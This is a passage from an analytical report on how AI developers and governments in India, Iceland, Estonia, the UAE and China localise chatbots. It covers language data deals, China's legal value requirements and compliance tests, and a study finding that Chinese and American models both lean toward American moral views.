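Anthropic already has paying customers in India, many of whom build software. Nearly half of Claude use in the country is for computing and mathematical tasks. The company's annualized Indian revenue doubled between October 2025 and the opening of the Bengaluru office, and its customers include Air India and the payments company Razorpay. This business is a stronger reason for the office than for the language work. A programmer who uses Claude to fix code will probably keep paying whether or not Claude writes good Kannada. Better Kannada matters more if the public has to talk to the customer's product, as with a bank's helpline.

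Competition gives companies another reason to align their AI with Indian users' values, because users who are unhappy with ChatGPT can switch to Gemini, often for free. It is hard to tell how much competition affects the values of these products, because companies also compete on price and by bundling their apps with phone plans.

Companies may also want the government's goodwill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company all attended an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. OpenAI is working with the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, and agreed to become the first customer of a Tata company's data-center business. Anthropic supports a WhatsApp helpline that lets people check the progress of a court case in their own language. India has about 50 million pending cases, so this could help many people who will never buy a subscription. The helpline also gives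 Anthropic a public role in a country whose AI rules will affect its business.

The companies have published little about how they weigh these motives. OpenAI's explanation, the size of the market, fits both the choice of languages and the free subscriptions that it and others offered. Goodwill and competition were probably also reasons, but either would have been weaker in a country with few users.

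### The free offers and what came after them

In July 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search app, offered a free year of its $200 Pro plan to the 360 million customers of Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Indians downloaded the app 56 million times in the seven months the offer was open, more than nine times as often as in the period before. OpenAI followed in November with a free year of ChatGPT Go, and Google gave some customers of Reliance Jio, Airtel's rival, 18 free months of its paid plan.

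The offers cost the companies revenue at first. Spending in Indian AI apps fell by 22% in November 2025 and by another 18% in December. ChatGPT, which earns more than 60% of the total, lost over half its Indian in-app revenue in those two months.

Perplexity closed its offer to new users in January 2026. From February to July, downloads were more than 90% lower than in the previous six months. But the app still had about 14 million monthly users in July, down 37% from its peak but more than five times its average before the offer. Revenue from the app rose by about 60% after the offer closed. The free plans renewed automatically, so some of that revenue may have come from people who forgot to cancel. Sensor Tower can't separate them from people who chose to pay.

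Appfigures, another firm that tracks app sales, estimates that Perplexity's Indian mobile app brought in $156,000 in net revenue in July 2026, up from $34,000 in January 2025. With 14 million monthly users, that is still only about one cent per user per month. The user and revenue figures come from different firms, and the revenue figure excludes web sales, but even ten times as much revenue would be very little per user compared with a plan that normally costs $200 a year.

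OpenAI had also closed its free offer to new users by February 2026. The first users to sign up reached the end of their free year in November, so it is too early to tell how many will pay to continue. That month, Singh still described converting users into subscribers as a challenge.

Indians are spending more on apps in general. *India Mobile App Market in Q1 2026*, a Sensor Tower analysis (Chen, 2026), estimates that in-app spending passed $300 million in the first quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier, and that ChatGPT was among the top three apps by revenue. But worldwide spending on AI apps rose by 108% in the second quarter, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 9to5Mac, so Indian spending on them would have to more than double in a year to raise the country's share of the total above 1%.

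Sneha Pandey, an analyst at Sensor Tower, expects "meaningful but gradual improvement" in Indian AI revenue and continued pressure on prices. If she is right, companies will have to keep funding work on Indian languages with money earned elsewhere, at least for consumer products. An AI company that is losing money could find this work easy to cut.

### Sarvam and public money

The Indian government also funds AI development directly through its IndiaAI Mission, which gives selected developers subsidized access to GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The best known of these developers, the startup Sarvam, used the subsidy to train a 105-billion-parameter model called Sarvam 105B. Sarvam treats localisation as part of the product and trains its models from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). Its models therefore inherit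 no values from another company's weights, though they may still learn foreign values from their training text.

Private investors have also put money into Sarvam. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* describes a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The government was set to receive a stake of 1% to 2% in return for the subsidized computing. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, no more than a tenth of the private round. Sarvam therefore has to earn a return for investors as well as meet the government's goals.

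On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other businesses on GPUs in India. According to Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026), six of the eight models were Chinese, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models have open weights, so Sarvam could offer them without building anything comparable. The next day, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a warning from Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan about dependence on foreign models. The launch drew an online backlash. *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, called Sarvam the "poster child" for India's effort to build AI suited to its own languages and cultures.

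Critics objected that taxpayers had supported a company that now sold Chinese models. Bordoloi defends Sarvam but partly agrees, and thinks public money was in effect subsidizing chips that mostly run foreign models. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar disputes this in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), saying that the subsidy helped train Sarvam 105B, while Token Factory runs on GPUs the company bought privately. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, found no misuse of the support, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

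That answers the accusation of misuse but doesn't fully settle the argument about public money. A subsidy for training leaves a company with more of its own money to spend on other things, including GPUs for Token Factory. However, the government got the Indian model it had helped pay for, and Sarvam needs income to train the next one. A startup that refused on principle to sell Chinese models might not survive to build anything. Bordoloi argues that selling these cheap and capable models can keep Sarvam in business while it does slower and more expensive research.

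Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the questions about Sarvam are legitimate but put more of the blame on government policy. They argue that India has picked a few companies to support without creating the wider industry those companies need, and that Sarvam's choices are a consequence. Their criticism fits the funding figures better than the charge of betrayal does, because a state that provides a small part of a company's money can't expect to decide what the company sells.

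Running a Chinese model in India gives Indian businesses more control over where their data goes, but the model keeps its default values unless those businesses pay to adjust them. Sarvam 105B is an Indian alternative, but Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that models built for India matched Indian values no better than global models did. Their study predates Sarvam 105B, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with the new model to find out whether India's public money has produced a closer match.

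## Iceland, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates: governments that deal directly with OpenAI

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers, far fewer than Assamese, which OpenAI left out of IndQA. Yet it was the first language other than English to feature in the development of GPT-4, according to *Head start for Icelandic*, a Government of Iceland press release from the day OpenAI announced the model in March 2023. Iceland moved ahead because its government had already paid for Icelandic data and sought companies to use it.

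Estonia later offered OpenAI a nationwide group of students, and the United Arab Emirates offered investment and a site for data centers. In the cost model, a government can make up for a small number of users by adding outside support (S) or taking over part of the fixed cost (F). In return, Iceland asked for better Icelandic, Estonia asked for a better tutor, and the Emirates reportedly hoped for a chatbot that shares the monarchy's political outlook.

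### Iceland: data and volunteers

Iceland began preparing long before ChatGPT. In 2014 its parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the status of Icelandic in the digital age, and from 2019 to 2023 the government ran a program that produced large collections of text, voice recordings and basic software. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, explains that for many small languages the local market is too small to pay for such work, which is Waldfogel's point about fixed costs. The government therefore paid for the core projects in full and refunded half of what companies spent on products that used the results. It released everything under licenses that let anyone, including foreign companies, use it for free.

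In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to show them what the country had to offer. The most successful meeting led to a partnership between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* says that a volunteer gave the model a prompt, chose the best of four answers and edited it into an ideal one, and that OpenAI used the results for further training. OpenAI reports that this method gets results with just 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still didn't produce correct Icelandic. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, the company's chief executive, attributes the difference to the general abilities of larger models. GPT-4 had learned a fair amount of Icelandic in pretraining, so the volunteers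 had usable answers to edit.

OpenAI gave examples but no scores, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-4 gained from the volunteers. When asked in Icelandic for Donald Duck's local name, GPT-3 invented one that means "Donald the Fool", while GPT-4 correctly answered Andrés Önd. OpenAI presents this as a difference between the two models, not as a result of the volunteers' work. After one round of training, GPT-4 could explain that Icelandic babies often nap outdoors in their prams, but gave the word for "wind" the wrong gender and left out an accent.

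Iceland later made a larger contribution, giving OpenAI more than four billion words of good Icelandic text by September 2024. The company used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to that date. Some of the text in Iceland's collections comes from novels. Authors worried about piracy and imitation, so the program agreed with the Writers' Union to cut manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and leave out the authors' names.

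Miðeind also wrote tests for OpenAI, and the results improved gradually with each update. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Miðeind pointed out that if the list comes mostly from English, Icelandic words break into more pieces, and each answer takes more computation. After discussing the problem with Miðeind, OpenAI adopted a larger and more multilingual list for GPT-4o, which probably helped speakers of other small languages too.

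These gains can be lost when a developer releases a model that is better overall but worse at a small language. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on Miðeind's leaderboard for Icelandic, above newer Claude models. Someone therefore has to keep testing, and Iceland has continued to pay for this kind of work. The Government of Iceland's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) includes a plan for dealing with foreign technology companies. Miðeind and the University of Iceland also joined a three-year, €7 million European project to build a language model for Germanic languages, especially the smaller ones. McKay reports in *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT* that Wales, with 874,700 Welsh speakers, has since made its own language agreement with OpenAI.

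Iceland paid for fluency and some cultural knowledge. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs acknowledged that work on multilingual models had focused heavily on language, and wanted it to cover culture, history and bias too. The ministry was preparing a campaign in which the public would help decide what counts as toxic or biased speech in Icelandic, because it didn't want to leave such decisions to technology companies alone. Icelanders may have had less to gain from work on values, since Wightman and colleagues found that the models' answers already matched those of people in Scandinavia unusually well.

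### Estonia: a country of test users

OpenAI's project in Estonia, whose language has about a million speakers, is for schools. In 2025 Estonia launched AI Leap, a national program named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into its schools in the 1990s. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial AI tools for schoolwork, often just to get quick answers. The program's first year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers.

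Those students were Estonia's main contribution. The organizers told e-Estonia, a website about the country's digital services, that they were offering Estonia "as a sort of testbed" for new AI learning apps. For a company studying how a chatbot affects learning, few places are better than a small country where every school takes part. Estonia also brought money, with a first-year budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. That is about €200 per student, although it has to cover more than the app. A presentation by Visak (2026), who runs the AI Leap Foundation, lists the Estonian Language Institute as the supplier of text and test data.

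Estonia's government had alternatives to OpenAI. The Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* mentioned talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and teachers later received premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The ministry also negotiated with Mistral but found that its product wasn't ready, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on student data and to store the data in agreed locations.

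The student app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. AI Leap continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short.

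The app keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Visak told Thian in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that students also use AI like a diary. When a student is in distress, he wants the model to recommend Estonian youth services and the local emergency number, 112, instead of the American 911. Estonian law treats the chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent.

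These changes reflect a value judgment by the psychologists that a student's own effort matters more than a quick answer. But they cover only a small part of what people disagree about. A student who asks the app whether to move abroad or stay near her parents may get a reply in good Estonian, with thoughtful questions, that still leans toward the model's default values.

The early results are mixed. About 900 students tried the app in late 2025, and many liked being asked questions. The national launch came only in late January 2026, after a change in the law gave schools a legal basis for using AI in lessons. By March, 7,700 of the program's 20,000 students had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five students in the program. In May OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students, which seems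 to count everyone with access.

Visak had anticipated the difficulty in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, pointing out that students already had AI tools in their pockets that answered everything. The app later scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report. Its net promoter score, the share who would strongly recommend it minus the share who wouldn't, was −27.5. Schools also differed widely. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper based on 33 interviews at five schools, describes some where people couldn't create an account.

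The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford and OpenAI to test whether the app helps students learn. The results were due in 2026, but OpenAI's November report, which Park summarizes, contained no measurements of learning. Estonia has expanded the program anyway. Eurydice, a European education network, reported that month that AI Leap now covers general and vocational education.

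### The Emirates: money and computing sites

In May 2025 OpenAI made partnerships with governments a standing offer, called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help countries build data centers, set up start-up funds and give their citizens a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-center project. OpenAI planned ten partnerships in the first phase and said the aim was to spread "democratic AI", which it defined to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

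The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Under the deal described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI and its partners would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American data centers. ChatGPT would become available "nationwide", which OpenAI explained only as enabling people across the country to use its technology.

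The main Emirati partner is G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also heads MGX, an investment company that was one of Stargate's first four equity funders, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. MGX bought shares in OpenAI itself in October 2025. These investments give OpenAI a stronger reason to accommodate the Emirati government than subscriptions from a country of this size ever could. In the cost model, S is so large for the UAE that the number of users hardly matters.

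Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published by the news site Semafor on 6 February 2026, reported that the two companies were working on a ChatGPT for the Emirates. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that it was for the government's use. He expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and wrote that it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said that the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source, and OpenAI may not have agreed to what the Emirates wanted.

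Amrani (2026), commenting on the Semafor story, found it odd that the Emirates didn't use its own models, even if they were less advanced. Albergotti's report suggests a reason. The country has spent years on models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture, but only the United States and China can build frontier models, so any other government that wants the best available model has to adapt a foreign one.

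OpenAI planned to do this with post-training, because retraining the model for one country would cost too much. For the dialect, OpenAI can draw on the Emirati Arabic already in the model's pretraining data. A political line is harder to enforce. Albergotti notes that a model's answers are somewhat unpredictable and that users can trick their way around its restrictions. The model's default values could also affect its answers to questions that nobody thought to cover.

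OpenAI and G42 do not appear to have announced a launch of this version by early December 2026, but other work with the government has moved ahead. Four days after the Semafor report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a deal with a G42 company as part of its plan to become an "AI-native government by 2027", starting with procurement and staffing. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi signed a series of agreements with OpenAI in November, after its crown prince met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

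The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. In a first pilot, AI will help check whether food imports meet the rules, and officials will still make the final decisions. Abu Dhabi plans to add AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to its workforce. The partnership began early in the year, around the time of the Semafor story, according to a senior official quoted in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). It is not public whether any of these systems will follow the monarchy's political line.

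### What OpenAI's localisation rules allow

OpenAI published its localisation rules on the same day as the Semafor story. Under these rules, ChatGPT must preserve the balance of facts, disclose what the law makes it leave out, and point out any information that localisation adds. However, OpenAI makes some of these promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, which may not include a version for civil servants.

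| OpenAI's promise | ChatGPT for the public | A version for government staff |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution or mass surveillance | applies | applies |
| No manipulation, and no undermining of civic participation | applies | applies |
| Same substance and balance of facts | applies | unclear |
| Disclosure of legally required omissions | applies | unclear |

The Icelandic project is older than the rules, but correcting GPT-4's grammar would clearly comply with them. Cultural knowledge is less straightforward. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs suggests that a model asked who discovered America might name Leif Erikson in Icelandic and Christopher Columbus in English. Each answer alone leaves out part of the history, so the choice of language changes the balance of facts. An answer that mentioned both men could start with a different one in each language and still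 follow the rule.

Estonia's app mainly changes how a model teaches. Refusing to write an essay straight away doesn't distort any facts, and giving a local emergency number makes safety information more useful. History lessons would be a harder test. Estonia teaches that the Soviet Union occupied it in 1940, while Russian officials say it joined voluntarily. The app can follow the Estonian curriculum here because the evidence supports its account. But if the curriculum played down a fact embarrassing to Estonia, OpenAI's rule would require the app to include that fact.

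In the Emirates, the two versions of ChatGPT raise different problems. The public will keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. For example, a user who asks about gay rights might see a notice that local law prohibits the reply. This follows the rules, but the user doesn't get the information.

A version that favored the monarchy's line would break the rule requiring balance if OpenAI offered it to the public. If only government staff used it, OpenAI could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though it presents its rules as applying everywhere. The ban on manipulation would still hold, but a civil servant could use the tool to draft a letter or a school text whose readers would see no notice of the model's political slant. OpenAI also has to disclose omissions only when the law requires them, and the law may not require a ruler's preferred account of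 events.

OpenAI writes these rules, interprets them and can change them. It also has a financial interest in the outcome, because an investment company led by the chairman of G42 owns part of OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI has made exceptions to its rules for the Emirates, but this would be hard for outsiders to check, because they can't easily test a model that only government employees can use.

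### Who speaks for a population

OpenAI promised partner countries AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", but it negotiates with their governments. A government usually asks for one position, and a model that always takes that position leaves out the people who disagree, even if most of the population agrees.

Elections give the Icelandic and Estonian governments some claim to speak for their people. But voters don't choose a party for its views on how a chatbot should behave, and small groups of experts and volunteers decided the details. Miðeind's 40 volunteers could judge grammar well enough, because fluent speakers mostly agree on it. If OpenAI had asked the same 40 people what advice to give about marriage or religion, the answers would have depended much more on who had volunteered.

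Estonia consulted more widely. AI Leap and two youth organizations held discussions with 950 students at 18 schools about how AI affects school and life, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). The students most often stressed that AI can't replace teachers and classmates. The discussions took place after the app's launch, so they could influence later versions but not the original design.

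The program also paid ethicists at the University of Tartu for an independent risk assessment, which AI Leap summarizes on its website. One of the 12 risks they identified is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with "the fundamental values of the Estonian state". Another is that the app may know too little about Estonian culture. The ethicists also warned that a domestic replacement for OpenAI's app might be worse and less secure.

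The state's values aren't necessarily those of everyone in Estonia. More than a quarter of residents named Russian as their mother tongue in the 2021 census, and the app normally replies in Estonian whatever language students speak at home. This fits the government's policy of moving all schools to teaching in Estonian, and it may help Russian-speaking students later. But the majority's government made this decision for a minority, on a question where the two groups often disagree.

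In the Emirates the gap is much wider. Foreign residents form most of the population and have no vote. Many of them speak languages such as Hindi, Malayalam or Tagalog, so a model that works well in Emirati Arabic mainly serves the minority who are citizens. Some citizens may also disagree with the monarchy's political views, but surveys are unlikely to show how many, because the country restricts political speech and people have reason to be careful about their answers.

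A government can reasonably want its software to follow its policies. An Estonian ministry would also expect an AI tool that drafts its letters to present the ministry's position. But an Indian shopkeeper in Abu Dhabi who applies to import food can't choose another government's AI to check his application. If the tool treated him worse because of the values built into it, he would have less chance of changing it than an Estonian voter would. Abu Dhabi's promise that officials will make the final decision protects him only if they are willing to overrule the tool.

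CSIS calls the Emirates nondemocratic and cites a magazine investigation into years of hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists by the government and the firm DarkMatter. G42, OpenAI's partner, reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter. OpenAI's red lines forbid mass surveillance and persecution, so they could matter more to dissidents than its rule about the balance of facts.

For private use, residents can also open the global version of ChatGPT, and Albergotti expects governments to struggle to control open-weight models that run on a phone. These alternatives make it harder for a state to impose its values through one official chatbot, unless it also restricts the others by law, as China does. But the alternatives have their own default values, which no one has paid to adapt to a Keralan nurse in Dubai.

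## China: values required by law

China can get a model that suits it without bargaining with OpenAI, because it has its own leading AI companies, its own investors, plenty of text in Chinese, and a law that requires developers to uphold specified values. It also has a big market. ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026) reports an official count for December 2025 equal to 42.8% of the population. Chinese models follow the government on political subjects, but on everyday moral questions those in the largest comparison answered more like Americans. This suggests that a big market, money, text and government pressure aren't enough to align models with a population's values.

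### What the law demands

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, require services for the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are 12 official slogans that include patriotism, harmony, equality and friendship. The same article bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or spreads ethnic hatred. It also requires respect for "social mores, ethics, and morality" but does not define them.

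The government's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final version. It required the generated content itself to "reflect" the socialist values and not to upset the economic order (AGORA, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). The final version puts the duty on the people who provide and use the service, and leaves out the economic order. It also exempts companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

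A service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. If the service later produces illegal content, the company must stop that output, retrain the model and report what happened. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to comply and block one that operates from abroad.

### How companies test for socialist values

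The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, makes these duties specific by listing 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

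A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated every month, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, and drop the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

A model can't pass by refusing every political question. The company writes 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, customs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so the company has to give the model an acceptable account of the political system.

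In these tests, "socialist values" mostly means the absence of banned content. They don't check whether a model is patriotic or friendly, and none of the 31 risks concerns whether divorce is acceptable or when a son should defer to his father. The standard tells companies to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", but the 90% test doesn't compare those answers with a survey of the public. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard.

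It is hard to know how strictly companies follow these requirements. The American editors of the English translation doubt that the more demanding ones are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### What changed in 2026

Filing has become routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had completed it by the end of 2025. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had taken the easier route of building on a model that someone else had filed and registering with a local office. These apps must display the model's name and number. Each filed model can therefore pass its default values on to many products whose makers did not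 train a model themselves.

In July 2026 China extended its rules further into private life, to cover AI that imitates a person and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) explains that such services may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, add that companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month, must submit a security assessment. These rules reflect the regulators' judgement about how people should live.

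Enforcement has grown too. The law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. The government also said it would speed up work on a general AI law. In September the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns that false or biased training data harms a model's "value alignment" and can lead to illegal output. The framework is guidance and adds no test of public opinion.

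### What a condition of entry does to incentives

In the cost model, d is the share of its margin that a company stands to lose. A legal condition of entry pushes d towards 100%, but only for whatever the regulator checks. Suppose a company has 20 million Chinese users and earns $1 a year from each (both figures are invented). If 2% of them would leave over advice that sounds foreign, fixing the advice is worth $400,000 a year, while passing the security assessment is worth the full $20 million.

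The company will therefore spend heavily on passing the test. But a service that scores 99% gets the same market access as one that scores 91%, and the regulator does not reward a service for matching what Chinese people think about marriage. Only customers could reward that, and they would need a rival that does it better to switch to.

Foreign companies face the same condition. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) describes a new page where developers can submit declarations for AI apps they distribute in mainland China. Apple's own AI was among seven phone-based services that completed filing in July, according to a headline in the newspaper that published Zhang and Cai's article.

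### Political answers

The pressure seems to work on the subjects the regulator cares about. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, users found that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. This is consistent with the other findings, though it comes from a rival government.

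This is evidence of agreement with the government, but not necessarily with the population. Many Chinese people probably share the official view of Taiwan, so on that subject a compliant model may also be an aligned one. On other subjects, this is hard to check. The World Values Survey, the usual measure of a population's values, has no Chinese answers to some of its questions, including ones about security and political regimes, where the state's demands are strongest.

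### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Everyday morality is easier to measure. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4.

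The first questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The second questionnaire was 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which people rate from 1 to 10 whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified. The researchers had answers to these from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

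Each model answered both questionnaires in English and in Chinese, with no assigned nationality, as a Chinese person and as an American. It answered 20 times in each of these six combinations of language and persona. The researchers then standardized the ratings so that two respondents who ranked the items alike could match even if one gave higher marks overall. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same pattern of priorities, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones.

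All 20 models answered more like Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the effect of the participants' nationality was −0.30. This means that a model's similarity to a Chinese participant was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American one. The interaction with the model's origin was 0.03, which is how much smaller the gap was for Chinese models. Because of the way the researchers coded the two countries (+½ for China and −½ for the United States),

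gap = −0.30 + 0.03 × origin

The gap is about −0.285 for a Chinese model and −0.315 for an American one, so it is roughly a tenth smaller for the Chinese model. These figures come from 15 of the 20 models, because the other five, including Ernie 4.5 and Claude Opus 4, refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was smaller, about 0.175, and the model's origin made no detectable difference. This result is harder to interpret because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Chinese participants evidently disagreed a good deal among themselves. But every model leaned towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did, so this disagreement can't explain the whole result.

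### Asking in Chinese, or as a Chinese person

The gap of 0.30 already includes any benefit from using Chinese, because the researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' answers to the Chinese questionnaire. In a further analysis of the World Values Survey questions, using the participants' language rather than the other one raised similarity by 0.042 on average, and assigning the participants' nationality to the model raised it by 0.038. Both effects were under 0.02 on the other questionnaire.

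These changes moved the models in the expected direction, but the lean remained. The Chinese models also had no consistent advantage at playing Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, telling a model it was from the other country worked slightly better than telling it it was from its own, so American models gained a little more from the instruction to be Chinese. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the pattern was reversed. A company in Shanghai would probably gain little by adding "You are from China" to its system message.

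A few questions account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and, by a smaller margin, abortion and divorce. They rated corporal punishment and claiming benefits illegitimately as less justifiable. Chinese models, if anything, rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the difference came from care, the wish to spare others harm. Americans and models rated it above every other dimension, while Chinese participants rated it only average.

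Chinese developers have to train their models to refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square, but they have no legal reason to check what the models say about family matters. A model that complies on Tiananmen can therefore still give a mother in Henan a typically American view of her daughter's divorce.

### Why Chinese models lean American

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about causes, because the companies keep their training data secret. One possible cause is the English text that dominates the web. Chinese developers need as much text as they can get, and the national standard lets them use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. This fits the evidence that values from pretraining survive later training. But the amount of text can't explain everything, since Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that models matched Mongolia and Slovakia better than China.

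Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Distillation could transfer values, as it did in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment with small models. But the accusation concerns only one company, and all ten Chinese models lean the same way. Distillation also doesn't explain why the American models had those values in the first place.

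The third possible cause is standard post-training, which rewards models for being helpful, honest and harmless. A model that learns to avoid harm will rate care highly, as Americans do. This explains the result for care better than the one for casual sex. Chinese law may add to the effect, because the national standard lists discrimination and danger to anyone's physical or mental health among its 31 risks. A developer who trains a model to avoid those risks could make it less tolerant of corporal punishment than Chinese respondents are.

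The companies could narrow down the cause by giving their models the same questionnaires before and after post-training. If the models already lean American before post-training, the training text is the more likely cause. Haslett and colleagues think it unlikely that Chinese companies chose these values on purpose.

### Evidence on the other side

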